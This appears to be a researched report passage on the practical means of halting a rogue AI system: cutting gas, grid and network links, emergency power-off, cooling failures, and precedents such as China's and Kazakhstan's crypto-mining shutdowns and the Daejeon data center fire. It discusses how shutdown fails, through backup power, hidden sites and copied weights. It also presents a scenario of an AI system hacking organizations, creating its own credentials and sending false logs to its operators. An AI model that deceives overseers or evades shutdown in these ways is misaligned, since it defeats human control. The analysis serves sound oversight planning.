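A grid cut is even less effective at a campus with its own power plant. Crusoe's 300-megawatt gas plant in Abilene normally supplements grid power. Many plants need extra equipment to run without the grid, but if this plant's controls allow it, the campus would still have up to 300 megawatts after the utility opened its breakers, for as long as gas kept flowing.

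To stop that plant from outside, a government would have to cut off its gas. Gas usually reaches a power plant through a branch pipeline that ends at a metering station near the site. The pipeline company can close a valve there, remotely at some stations and by hand at others. If the branch serves only the data center, nobody else loses supply. Closing a valve farther upstream might also cut off homes, and restoring their gas is slow because technicians have to visit each one to check appliances and relight pilot lights.

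Once the company closed its valve, the plant would run on the gas left in the pipe. At 35 percent efficiency, generating 300 megawatts burns about 86,000 cubic meters of gas an hour. If the valve were 10 kilometers away on a pipe 30 centimeters wide, and the turbines kept working while the pressure fell from 50 bar to 30, the pipe would supply roughly 14,000 cubic meters, enough for ten minutes. If the valve were 100 meters away, the gas would last about six seconds.

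Road deliveries could not replace a pipeline at this scale, because a tanker of liquefied natural gas could supply 300 megawatts for only about 15 minutes. With a small gas engine and equipment to turn the liquid back into gas, the same tanker could supply one megawatt for about three days. A gas blockade, like a diesel one, would therefore take a long time to stop a few racks. Some turbines can also burn diesel from tanks on site.

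The government would have to cut off gas and grid power together, because if it closed only the gas valve, the campus would draw more from the grid, up to the limit of its connection. With both cut off, the site would still have its batteries and any backup generators. Restoring gas also takes longer than closing a breaker, because the pipeline company has to bring the pipe back up to pressure before the plant can restart. Restarting takes minutes for small gas engines but can take hours for plants that also make steam.

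Wind farms have no fuel to cut, so at Crusoe's wind site the equivalent step is to open the breakers between the turbines and the data center. Disconnecting the site from the grid might be enough, because most wind turbines need to synchronize with the grid's alternating current and shut down when they lose it. Batteries with suitable electronics can provide that current instead, and an operator who expected to lose the grid would have a reason to install them.

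### The Brown University ladder

Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published the white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) on October 28. The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully cut power to stop an AI system that had escaped the control of the company deploying it. If companies would not act voluntarily, it finds, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, and cutting grid power would be "at best a weak backstop".

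The paper places a power cut at the end of a ladder of six responses.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or the company deploying the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
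| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Forced network disconnection | Telecom carriers, internet exchanges, shared data centers | Officials must reach many companies, and one missed path is enough |
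| 6. Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues put grid power last because it is the least precise and most costly step. They think it would matter mainly in moderately dangerous cases, because officials might ignore legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency and the developer would deal with a mild problem. In their example, a mid-sized company licenses a closed AI model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new credentials for itself and sends the company false logs. The original developer can't switch off the adapted version because it has no control over it.

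The earlier steps can fail for four reasons: the developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, the system may have turned the developer's monitoring and credentials against it, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. The paper argues that these problems are not independent, because a capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. This is a good argument against relying on several safeguards that all depend on the same staff and logs. Different staff operate a substation breaker, using different controls, which is the best reason to keep it as an option.

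The paper then identifies five ways a power cut could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power on site, and uncertainty about which law and which institution would apply. Backup power is the biggest problem at step 6, the point for which the paper reserves grid disconnection, because by then the operator has refused to shut down or nobody can reach it. An operator that refuses can also keep the generators fueled, and if nobody can be reached, the generators still start automatically. In a shared building, cutting grid power would also push every other tenant onto backup power, whereas the landlord could open the breakers to the rented racks alone.

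Finding the machines may be harder than cutting their power. The paper notes that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Two eight-chip servers can run a trillion-parameter model and draw less than 30 kilowatts, which is less than a thousandth of the threshold for PJM's registry.

A grid cut is a "weak backstop" against the shared data centers in the paper's example, which sell reliability and nearly always have generators. That description is too pessimistic for training halls like Microsoft's near Atlanta, where a cut would stop the AI chips almost at once if officials could get the order to the utility.

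### Why Barnett and colleagues reach a different answer

Barnett and colleagues judge that shutting down an AI system confined to data centers is technically fairly simple, which seems to contradict the Brown paper. The papers disagree mostly because they make different assumptions.

Barnett and colleagues treat finding the machines as a separate task, which they say could be "effectively impossible". They are optimistic about a shutdown once the authorities know where the system is running. Colgan and colleagues count the search as part of the shutdown. The two groups would probably agree about a system in an unknown building.

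They also consider different kinds of shutdown. The Brown paper is about cutting power from outside. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown by any means, and elsewhere in their paper they say that controls at the data center itself, such as kill switches for chips, face no technological hurdle. If the authorities can get to the controls inside, backup power won't prevent a shutdown, because staff can shut the servers down remotely or use the emergency power-off, which also disconnects the batteries.

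Third, they consider different governments. Barnett and colleagues ask what technology a halt would require and describe states that prepare for one by registering data centers, tracking chips and carrying out regular inspections. Colgan and colleagues ask what US officials could lawfully do now. The registry and the Texas protocols are small steps toward the preparation Barnett and colleagues describe, although they are meant for electricity shortages and leave out small sites.

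For a system that has spread across personal computers, Barnett and colleagues suggest only research into drastic measures such as switching off parts of the grid. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere, and write that a power cut is unlikely to work if a system can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

Barnett and colleagues and Colgan and colleagues still disagree about the case of a known building whose operator refuses to comply. Barnett and colleagues are right that disconnecting the building is simple, since an engineer with the electrical drawings could probably cut every source of power within an hour of getting in. But getting in could take much longer, as Colgan and colleagues rightly argue, because a court order takes time and US authorities have no established procedure for this. They criticize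 current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to do it. For a known building, a government could address much of this in advance by collecting the drawings, naming the engineers who would go in and preparing the court application.

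## China and Kazakhstan: cutting power to cryptocurrency mines

Cutting power to stop a computer system is still mostly a plan in the United States, but China and Kazakhstan have done it to a whole industry, cryptocurrency mining. A mine is a data center whose specialized machines all run one simple program to earn digital coins, mostly bitcoin. In June 2021, Chinese provinces ordered power companies to cut off power to mines. In January 2022, Kazakhstan shut down its national internet, which took the mines there offline, and weeks later it cut their power.

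Mining is a useful test case because anyone can estimate the worldwide computing rate from public records. Outsiders can therefore measure the effect of a government's order without relying on claims by the government or the miners.

### Measuring mines from outside

Mining machines guess at the answer to a numerical puzzle. Whoever finds an answer adds a block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and collects new coins. Each guess is called a hash, and the number of guesses that all the machines make per second is the network's hashrate. Nobody counts the guesses, but the ledger records when each block appeared and how difficult the puzzle was. Finding a block takes an average of difficulty × 2³² guesses, so

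hashrate ≈ difficulty × 2³² ÷ average seconds between blocks.

In mid-May 2021 Bitcoin's mining difficulty was about 25 trillion and blocks appeared roughly every ten minutes. At that rate, miners were making about 180 billion billion guesses per second, or 180 exahashes per second (EH/s). If a government switched off half the machines, blocks would start to take 20 minutes. Bitcoin's software resets the difficulty after every 2,016 blocks, normally about two weeks, to bring the interval back to ten minutes.

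The estimate is noisy over short periods because finding a block is partly luck. A normal day has 144 blocks, and chance typically moves that number by about 8 percent. Over three hours, when 18 blocks are expected, the typical error is about 24 percent. A 12 percent fall over an afternoon could therefore be chance, and needs support from other data. A fall of a third that lasts a month is unmistakable.

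The ledger does not show where the machines are. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, gets location data from mining pools, whose members combine their machines and share the earnings. Pools can infer a miner's location from the internet address it connects from. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that four pools with about 37 percent of the network's computing power supplied this data. Miners can disguise their location by connecting through a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy, a server that passes on their traffic under its own address.

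### China, May and June 2021

China had 75.5 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining in September 2019 and 46 percent in April 2021, according to the Cambridge figures. Every year, many Chinese miners trucked their machines from Xinjiang, where the machines ran mainly on coal power, to Sichuan for the cheap hydropower of the rainy season. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 percent over the 2020 rainy season.

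On May 21, 2021, the Chinese government's Financial Stability and Development Committee announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and the provinces followed with their own measures. According to China Services Info's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining*, on May 25 Inner Mongolia put industrial parks, data centers, cloud companies and internet cafes under supervision, and on June 9 Qinghai ordered every mine in the province to close. Inner Mongolia presumably included all these businesses because a mine can be disguised as any of them.

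Sichuan was the last of the big mining provinces to act, just as the rainy season was starting. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down*, its development commission and energy bureau told electricity companies on Friday, June 18, to "screen, clean up and terminate" mining by Sunday, June 20. The two agencies named 26 companies, including Heishui Kedi Big Data Tech. They also told local governments to look for other mines and report by June 25, according to CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown*. The mines lost power in the early hours of Sunday, less than two days after the notice.

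The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply* reported that the energy bureau had prepared by meeting with state power companies earlier in June to find out how many mines they supplied. The 26 companies were the easiest to find because they had registered with the government and set up in designated industrial zones. Smaller mines that bought electricity privately from small power plants were not in the State Grid's records, and The Block expected the order to work less well on them. On the day of the notice, the energy bureau told Caixin Global that it was still checking whether the documents circulating online were genuine (*Sichuan to shutter crypto mining in sweeping crackdown*, 2021). The operator of an AI data center could have the same doubt about an order to halt, and would have good reason to check it before obeying.

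### How far the rate fell, and how it recovered

*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the worldwide hashrate fell by 38 percent in June, roughly China's share before the crackdown. Other measurements give a larger fall. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) estimates from the drop in total hashrate that 51 percent of Bitcoin's computing was exposed to the ban. The lowest daily reading, 57 EH/s on June 27, was about 70 percent below the level before the ban, but the lowest reading usually partly reflects chance. The monthly figure is the most cautious. If China had 46 percent of the network and the network lost 38 percent, at least four-fifths of Chinese mining stopped, provided that miners elsewhere did not also cut back. This is consistent with the 90 percent that Chinese state media claimed.

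The worldwide hash rate then recovered faster than the miners' losses would suggest. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that it was back to 194 EH/s by December 21, nearly the level before the ban. In February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s. So the worldwide effect of the largest deliberate shutdown of computers on record lasted about six months.

Bitcoin's payment system drove part of this. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that Bitcoin pays out the same number of new coins per block however many machines compete for them. Once the difficulty adjusted to the loss of half the network, a machine still running in Texas would earn about twice as many coins as before. Owners of idle machines in China therefore had a strong reason to ship them abroad, and companies elsewhere had a reason to buy more. Between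 the end of April and the end of August, the US share rose from 16.8 to 35.4 percent and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 percent. Some of the new capacity came from machines that had never been in China, and hashrate figures can't be used to distinguish these from the machines that moved.

### Mining that came back, or never left

The Cambridge data showed no mining in China in July and August 2021. In September they showed 30 EH/s, or 22.3 percent of the world total, which made China the second-largest mining country. In January 2022 its share was 21.1 percent.

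The Centre doubts that miners could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. It thinks a good number of them had kept running all summer behind foreign proxies, then grew confident enough to switch to proxies inside China. Miners earn slightly more through a nearby proxy, because an answer that arrives late may lose to someone else's. In August, Ireland and Germany together appeared to have 9.2 percent of world mining, or about 11 EH/s, although the Centre knows of no significant mines in either country. Even if all of that was Chinese, it would explain only about a third of September's figure, so the remaining miners must have used proxies elsewhere or restarted.

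The reported zero was therefore wrong, but the ban did stop most Chinese mining for a time. The fall in the worldwide hashrate is better evidence of this, because a machine whose location is hidden by a proxy still counts toward the worldwide total while it is running.

Hidden mining has continued in China. The Centre says that underground miners use electricity from outside the grid and spread their machines over many small sites. Surplus power in Xinjiang and Sichuan has drawn some former miners back, according to a Reuters report summarized by cryptonewz (2025). Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, ranks China third in the world in June 2026, with 12.2 percent of the hashrate (about 115 EH/s). That is 8 percent less than a year earlier, which he attributes to enforcement in Xinjiang. Philpot works for Luxor, which sells mining hardware and software. *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining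 Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that Luxor's Hashrate Index combines pool data with data on machine sales and mining firmware use. Miners should find it harder to fool this method with a proxy than the Cambridge method, but the result is still an estimate. CryptoQuant, another data company, put China's share at 15 to 20 percent in late 2025.

A reasonable range for the energy use of mining machines now in service is 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses. At that rate, Luxor's estimate of 115 EH/s would require 2,300 to 3,450 megawatts. The first loss of load in Virginia in July 2026 was 2,970 megawatts. If Luxor's estimate is even roughly right, China has about that much illegal computing running five years after the ban, even though the state owns most of the grid. Some local officials may know about the mines and tolerate them because they buy electricity that would otherwise go to waste.

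### Kazakhstan, January 2022

Kazakhstan had cheap coal power and a border with Xinjiang. TechSpot's *Bitcoin's global hashrate tumbles after Kazakhstan shuts off country's internet* cites an estimate that nearly 88,000 machines were moved from China to Kazakhstan. The country's electricity demand rose by about 8 percent in 2021, and shortages followed. That November, the mining company Xive gave up a site in the south and began relocating, as McGregor (2021) reported in *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*.

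On January 5, 2022, during violent protests over energy prices, Kazakhstan's government cut off the internet. The Internet Society's *National shutdown* dates the outage from 11:00 UTC that day to January 10, with partial restorations lasting a few hours. Cloudflare (2022), which carries a large share of web traffic, found that three of these restorations coincided with public announcements by the president.

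A mining machine uses very little bandwidth, but it has to receive data on each new block and send back its answers. Without a connection, it works on an outdated puzzle and earns nothing. The worldwide hashrate fell from about 205 to 177 EH/s, or 13 percent, during Kazakhstan's internet blackouts, according to bne IntelliNews' *Internet blackouts amid Kazakhstan crisis 'knock 13.4% off Bitcoin hashrate'* (2022). The loss of 28 EH/s is close to the Cambridge Centre's figure of 27 EH/s for all Kazakh mining at its peak in October, so the shutdown may have taken nearly the whole Kazakh industry offline within hours.

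That match could be partly luck. ForkLog (2022) reported that by January 6, with the internet still down, the estimate was 179 EH/s, already higher than on January 4. Over such short periods, chance can easily produce a 13 percent change in either direction. TechSpot provides better evidence, reporting that four pools popular with Kazakh miners lost computing power at about the time of the shutdown. But some carriers kept working, so at least a few mines could have stayed connected.

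An internet shutdown also leaves the power on. The hashrate includes only guesses that reach the network, so it would have fallen by the same amount whether the machines were off or still running without a connection.

Later that month, Kazakhstan cut off miners' power to save electricity. In a memo dated January 21, the national grid operator, KEGOC, canceled all planned supply to miners from January 24 until midnight on January 31, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022). Allcom's *Kazakhstan Shuts Down Crypto Mining Farms Till February* reported that all 69 registered mining companies got letters. The head of their trade association said KEGOC had stopped supplying them on January 17, according to Neftegaz.RU's *Kazakhstan power operator cuts crypto miners off the grid*. KEGOC then extended the cut to February 7, and ForkLog's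 *Power outages for miners in Kazakhstan extended for another week* reported that many miners had begun leaving the country.

On January 25, a day after the power cutoff to miners officially began, a failure on a major power line blacked out much of Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. The cutoff had not left the grid with enough spare capacity to prevent the blackout.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the power cut separately. The Cambridge series ends in January, and growth in other countries pushed the worldwide hashrate to a record in February. Kazakhstan's January figure is surprisingly high at 24.8 EH/s, only 9 percent below its October peak. If every mine had been off for the five days without internet and the eight days of the official power cut, the monthly average would have been nearer 16 EH/s. Either many mines kept running, or the pool data do not capture short outages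 well. If mines did keep running, they were most likely unregistered ones, because KEGOC had no address for sending them letters.

| Measure | From order to effect | Measured effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban, 2021 | Under two days in Sichuan; five weeks from the national announcement to the lowest worldwide rate | Worldwide rate down 38% in June | Still in force; mining reappeared in the data within three months |
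| Kazakh internet shutdown, 2022 | Hours | Worldwide rate down about 13%, from noisy data | Government restored access after five days |
| Kazakh power cut, 2022 | Three days' notice, or less if supply stopped on January 17 | No separate measurement | Planned for eight days, then extended by a week |

Kazakh mines could restart as soon as the connection or the power came back, because a mining machine has no long calculation to resume. The industry later shrank for other reasons, and by June 2026 Kazakhstan had about 15 EH/s, or 1.6 percent of the world total. Philpot attributes the decline to years of electricity rationing, compulsory coin sales and action against illegal mines.

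### Differences between a mine and an AI data center

Mines usually have no backup power, because the owner loses only the coins the machines would have earned during an outage. A utility can therefore stop a mine by opening a breaker. Philpot quotes Ethan Vera of Luxor as saying that mines can power down "in an instant", which the AI capacity replacing them "can't yet do". His claim about AI capacity is true of sites with backup power, like those in Virginia, where an order like Sichuan's would only start the generators, but not of the AI chips in Microsoft's hall near Atlanta.

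A miner can move hardware much more easily than the operator of an AI data center can. A typical mining machine in 2021 weighed about 15 kilograms, drew about three kilowatts and worked independently of its neighbors, so its owner could sell it or run it in a warehouse with a strong electrical supply and an ordinary internet connection. Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026) describes a company that sells used machines and offers buyers places to run them in Paraguay and Texas. AI chips have resale value too, but few warehouses could supply the networks and cooling that a large training run needs, and the operator would struggle to set up the run again in secret.

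China's miners needed months to find new sites and ship their equipment. An AI developer with spare chips abroad may not need to move any hardware, because it only has to copy the weights. If it had to buy or rent thousands of chips to continue a training run, its delay might be closer to the miners'.

Covert operation is also a bigger risk for a finished model than for a training run. Two servers running a trillion-parameter model draw about as much power as ten mining machines, and Chinese inspectors have evidently missed far larger loads. A training campus that draws a hundred megawatts at one site would be hard to hide from its electricity supplier.

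The government would also lack the public data that makes the mining cases so informative. No public ledger records how much computing AI data centers do, so a hidden restart would not show up in any worldwide total. Inspectors would have to look for it in electricity meter readings, fuel records and network traffic, or inspect the machines in person.

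## Daejeon, 2025: losing power and cooling inside the building

Utilities could stop the mines in China and Kazakhstan from outside, but halting a data center with working backup power usually takes someone inside the building. In September 2025, staff at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon had to turn off hundreds of undamaged systems because a fire had disabled the cooling.

### The fire

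The National Information Resources Service runs the data centers behind South Korea's online government services. At about 8:15 p.m. on September 26, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a fifth-floor server room at its Daejeon center, according to the official timeline in the National AI Strategy Committee's subsequent reform plan, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026). Workers were moving the room's UPS batteries to the basement to separate them from the servers. Segye Ilbo's *국정자원 행정시스템 709개 모두 복구* reported that the workers had not properly cut the power first, and that police referred 19 people to prosecutors, including the agency's director.

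Staff cut power to the burning room at 11:02 p.m. They shut down the rest of the building between 2:50 and 6:20 the next morning, finishing about ten hours after the fire began. Most of these systems were far from the fire, but the cooling had failed, according to The Korea Daily's *Operations remain halted for 647 government systems after data center fire*. The government also wanted to limit the damage quickly, so staff skipped the standard shutdown procedure, according to Asia Business Daily's *87 Administrative Systems Restored*, but the shutdown still took three and a half hours.

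Officials first counted 647 stopped systems: 96 destroyed by the fire and 551 turned off by staff. Two weeks later they raised the total to 709, so the agency evidently did not have a reliable list of what ran in its own building. The acting head of the National Fire Agency told parliament that it had also been difficult to get the building's blueprints during the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *Acting Fire Agency Chief* (2025). A government that wanted to halt a private data center would probably have even less information about the building and its systems.

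The worst data loss was on the G-Drive, a shared drive where officials could each store up to 30 gigabytes of files. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* describes it as the only one of the 96 destroyed systems without a backup. It held 858 terabytes, which an Interior Ministry source said was too much to back up. ZDNet Korea's *3000억 DR 시장 열린다* (2026) instead attributes the loss to backup equipment being in the same space as the servers and to a failure of real-time copying to another site. Other systems may have lost smaller amounts of data, because the agency backed up its main systems online every day but made offline copies of everything only once a month.

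The weights of a large AI model are much easier to back up. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, copying the G-Drive would take about eight days, compared with 13 minutes for a one-terabyte model. Destroying a data center would therefore erase a finished model only if its developer had neglected to keep a copy elsewhere.

### Cutting power downstream of the backup

Grid power and backup power reach the servers through the same final switchboards and cables. A break in these downstream of the UPS stops the servers even if the backup generators have plenty of diesel.

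*Major data center power failure (again)* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, 2024) describes an accidental cut of this kind in Portland, Oregon, where Cloudflare kept servers in a building that Flexential operated. On March 26, 2024, four switchboards failed at about the same time, apparently because someone had set their breakers to trip at too low a current. Every Cloudflare server in the building lost power, even though the grid feed, the generators and the UPS kept working. Cloudflare's main customer controls were working again within seven minutes because other data centers took over automatically.

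To do the same thing deliberately, an engineer could open the breakers on the output side of each UPS. At three minutes for each of the 40 power blocks in the Argonne template, one engineer would need two hours and four would need half an hour. Servers in racks with their own batteries would run a little longer, until the batteries were empty or someone disconnected the batteries too.

A fire department in the United Arab Emirates has already cut both the normal supply and the backup at a commercial data center. On March 1, 2026, unidentified objects struck an Amazon Web Services site there and started a fire. Amazon said that firefighters shut off power "to the facility and generators", according to CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* reported that the company was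 still waiting for permission to restore power more than five hours after the strike. Public officials had therefore both stopped the site and controlled when it could restart. This was an easy case, though, because Amazon wanted the fire out and had no reason to resist.

### Emergency power-off

One person can make a similar cut with an emergency power-off system. EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* (2012) describes a common American design with a push button at each main exit from the server room. Pressing any one of them opens a large switch or trips the breakers that feed the room. The system also turns off the room's dedicated air conditioning and closes duct dampers to contain smoke, but the lights can stay on. It must also disconnect the UPS batteries from the servers, according to Codebookcity's *National Electrical Code articles and explanations*.

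The button is mainly for firefighters, who need to use hoses without touching live equipment. Any authorized person at the door can press it. On its *Emergency Power Off* page, UC San Diego's computer science department asks people to contact its staff first about a danger in the server room, but to press the button themselves if no staff are available.

Not every data center has an emergency power-off button. The National Electrical Code, a model code that US states and cities adopt with their own changes, requires one in data centers designed under Article 645, an optional article that offers easier rules for wiring under raised floors in exchange. Emergency power-off is not mandatory for data centers, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You*. A hall with overhead cables gets little from the easier wiring rules, as Mission Critical Magazine's *The 2011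 NEC Brings Change to IT Equipment* points out, so its owner has little reason to install the button. The code also allows an alternative for certain critical operations. California's workplace safety rules are stricter. *Section 2565.3* of the California Code of Regulations requires a disconnect for all electronic equipment in an information technology room, with an exception for certain integrated electrical systems.

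Owners dislike the emergency power-off (EPO) button because one press can cut power despite everything they spent on backup. On August 29, 2021, someone at the New York subway's control center accidentally pressed one that was missing its protective cover. According to Mass Transit's *MTA’s Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error* (2021), equipment connected to one power distribution unit went off at 9:06 p.m. Staff reset the breakers at 10:30 and had all systems back to normal at 11:15. Investigating engineers blamed the delay on poor organization and a lack of equipment to monitor the power supply. In April 2007, a disgruntled technician deliberately shut down the data center that controlled California's electrical grid by pressing its EPO button, according to Miller's *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button* (2007).

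A government can use emergency power-off very quickly once an official is at the door. How much it stops depends on the wiring. A room-wide button stops the whole room, but a large campus has many rooms. The New York button controlled a single distribution unit. The Argonne template has 480 such units for 100 megawatts, so a button on one would stop only about 14 of NVIDIA's eight-chip servers. The operator can also reset the breakers as soon as the officials leave, unless the officials lock the breakers open or have them guarded.

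### When cooling stops and the power stays on

A data hall that loses cooling while its chips keep running warms up quickly. The time before it overheats depends on how much air, water and metal can absorb the heat. The estimates below use assumed quantities and are meant only to show the scale.

| What fails | Assumptions | Approximate result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling for an air-cooled rack | 58 kW from four servers; surroundings absorb as much heat as a ton of steel | Air warms by 10°C in about a minute and a half |
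| Chillers for a liquid-cooled rack, with pumps still running | 120 kW; 200 liters of water in the loop | Water warms by 20°C in a little over two minutes |
| Pumps for a liquid-cooled rack | 1 kW per chip; little metal and liquid around it | Chip warms by 30 to 40°C in 15 to 20 seconds |

Many servers are rated for incoming air up to about 35°C, so an air-cooled hall that normally runs at 25°C would reach the limit after warming by 10 degrees. Large rooms with less powerful equipment take longer to overheat. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Seemingly basic power problems in state-of-the-art data centers*, a practitioner recalled that a 150,000-square-foot hall was above 90 degrees, presumably Fahrenheit, when he arrived about 20 minutes after being called. Liquid coolant can absorb a lot of heat, but it no longer carries heat away from the chip if the pumps stop. Designers therefore often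 put pumps on backup power and may add tanks of cold water to keep cooling going during an interruption.

AI chips use temperature sensors to protect themselves from overheating. Above a first limit, often around 90°C, a chip lowers its clock speed to produce less heat. If the temperature keeps rising, the chip or its server switches off at a second limit, usually several degrees higher. The exact limits vary by chip model. A large training run can go only as fast as its slowest chip, so it could slow drastically or fail while most of the hardware was still on. Copies of a finished AI model would stop one by one as their own servers overheated.

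Automatic protection does not always prevent damage. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, some machines shut themselves down, but others overheated and crashed, and the outage caused several million dollars in equipment damage.

When cooling fails, staff can keep some computers running by shutting down others. On August 29, 2025, a UPS failed at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, cutting power to 1.2 megawatts of equipment. According to the laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025), all the chillers and water pumps then stopped, even though they were in three sets, each on its own UPS. The data center overheated, and staff began shutting down computers to reduce the heat. Four days later, the laboratory still didn't know why all the cooling had failed together.

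Stopping the cooling on purpose, for example by cutting off water to a site's cooling towers, would be a poor way for a government to halt a model. It could ruin hardware, and the operator could respond as Brookhaven's staff did. With the rest of the hall off, a few large fans and an open door could probably remove the heat from the two servers that a trillion-parameter model needs.

### Orderly and abrupt shutdowns

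In an orderly shutdown of an AI hall, the software stops accepting work, saves a checkpoint and finishes writing files to storage. Staff then turn off the servers, followed by the storage and networks that the servers depend on. An emergency power-off cuts power to the servers, storage and networks all at once, without time for these steps.

The hardware usually survives, but a large site has so many parts that some failures are likely. Lee Jaeyong, director of the National Information Resources Service, said that shutting systems down out of order had stressed their components and that staff sometimes had to replace parts before a system would restart, Asia Business Daily reported. SLAC, a US physics laboratory, says that outages usually damage some of the hardware that controls its particle accelerator. It turns off sensitive equipment before planned outages because returning power can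 harm it, according to its *Power outage recovery task force meeting* (2024). SLAC's equipment is older and more specialized than AI servers, so the same failure rate would not apply to them.

An abrupt power cut can also corrupt a file a computer is writing at that moment. If that file is a training checkpoint, engineers have to go back to the previous one, so well-designed software keeps the old checkpoint until the new one is complete. The weights of a finished model are at little risk because computers only read them when serving users.

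An operator can usually afford to lose a little over an hour of training since the last checkpoint. At a 100-megawatt site with 55,000 chips, that loss comes to about $180,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, probably less than the price of one of the site's servers. If officials have already cut the outside network and have a few minutes to spare, they could let the operator save a checkpoint before the shutdown.

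Restarting a data center can take much longer than stopping it. Prince and colleagues call turning on a large one from nothing a cold start. Cloudflare needed about 72 hours for a cold start after a blackout in November 2023, and about 10 hours at the same site in March 2024. The company had spent the months between preparing for another failure, which probably explains much of the difference.

Recovery in Daejeon took far longer. The fire was completely out by 6 p.m. on September 27. Staff restored cooling on the lower floors at 5:30 the next morning, turned on the network and security equipment at 11:25 a.m., and began restoring systems at 8 p.m. Asia Business Daily reported the official count of restored systems over the following weeks.

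| Date in 2025 | Systems restored | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30 | 87 of 647 | 13.4% | Asia Business Daily |
| October 9 | 193 of 709 | 27.2% | Asia Business Daily |
| October 15 | 309 of 709 | 43.6% | Asia Business Daily |
| October 21 | 424 of 709 | 59.8% | Asia Business Daily |
| October 28 | 564 of 709 | 79.5% | Asia Business Daily |
| November 14 | 693 of 709 | 97.7% | National AI Strategy Committee |
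| December 30 | 709 of 709 | 100% | National AI Strategy Committee |

All 40 of the most important systems were back by October 31. The last 16 systems to return were ones the government moved to its data center in Daegu. The government set aside 178 billion won (roughly $120 million) for the recovery, mostly to buy or rent computer equipment.

Fire damage explains only part of the delay. Of the 647 systems in the first count, 330 were on the fifth floor and 317 were on floors the fire did not reach. Staff had restored only 193 systems in the whole building by October 9, so at least 124 of those 317 were still off after 11 days of work. Lee said the systems depended on one another and on other agencies, so staff had to restore them in a particular order and check each one on site.

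An AI data center should restart much faster than the 95 days Daejeon took. Daejeon was an aging center in a leased building, with hundreds of different systems whose software belonged to separate ministries. AI halls contain thousands of nearly identical servers under common control software. Smoke, dust and a shortage of spare equipment also slowed the work in Daejeon, but everyone involved wanted the systems back, which would not be true of a deliberate shutdown. The 95 days are therefore a poor guide to how long a deliberate power cut would keep an AI site off. Cloudflare's 10 to 72 hours is a better guide for an undamaged building, although its servers did different work.

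The services in Daejeon stayed down largely because few could run elsewhere. Only 28 of the 647 systems had standby servers for use in a disaster, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025), and none of the 96 destroyed systems did. The Interior Ministry now plans to run its 76 most important systems at two data centers each and restore them within an hour of a disaster, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. If that works, cutting all power to one building will still stop every machine inside, but the public will lose those services for an hour at most.

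## Facebook, Egypt and Iran: cutting network connections

Cutting a data center's network connections leaves its machines running, unlike cutting the power, but isolates them from users, the developer's other sites and the rest of the internet. The best evidence on how this works comes from Facebook, which accidentally disconnected all its data centers in October 2021, and from Egypt and Iran, whose governments each took almost the whole country offline.

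### How a data center reaches the outside

A large data center usually buys connections from several telecom carriers. Their fiber-optic cables follow separate routes and enter the building at different points, so that one digging accident can't take the site offline. The cables end in rooms where the carriers' equipment connects to the site's own routers, which send each piece of data on toward its destination. In a shared building, tenants can also connect directly to one another with cables run through these rooms.

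Big companies add private lines between their own sites. *10x backbone* (2025) describes two separate networks at Meta, formerly Facebook. One links data centers to smaller facilities where Meta connects with outside carriers, and the other links the data centers to each other. In Meta's newer design for a metropolitan area, each data center connects to two rings of fiber. A single cut in a ring has little effect because traffic can go around the other way. It would therefore be easier to disconnect a data center by cutting the cables where they enter the building.

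Meta is also building much larger links for AI because the clusters it wants no longer fit on one campus. Each pair of fibers can carry 51.2 terabits per second, and the connection between two AI sites has twice the capacity of the global backbone that Meta spent ten years building. These lines don't pass through public exchanges. If officials cut off a site's carriers but missed its private lines, data could travel to a sister site and reach the internet from there.

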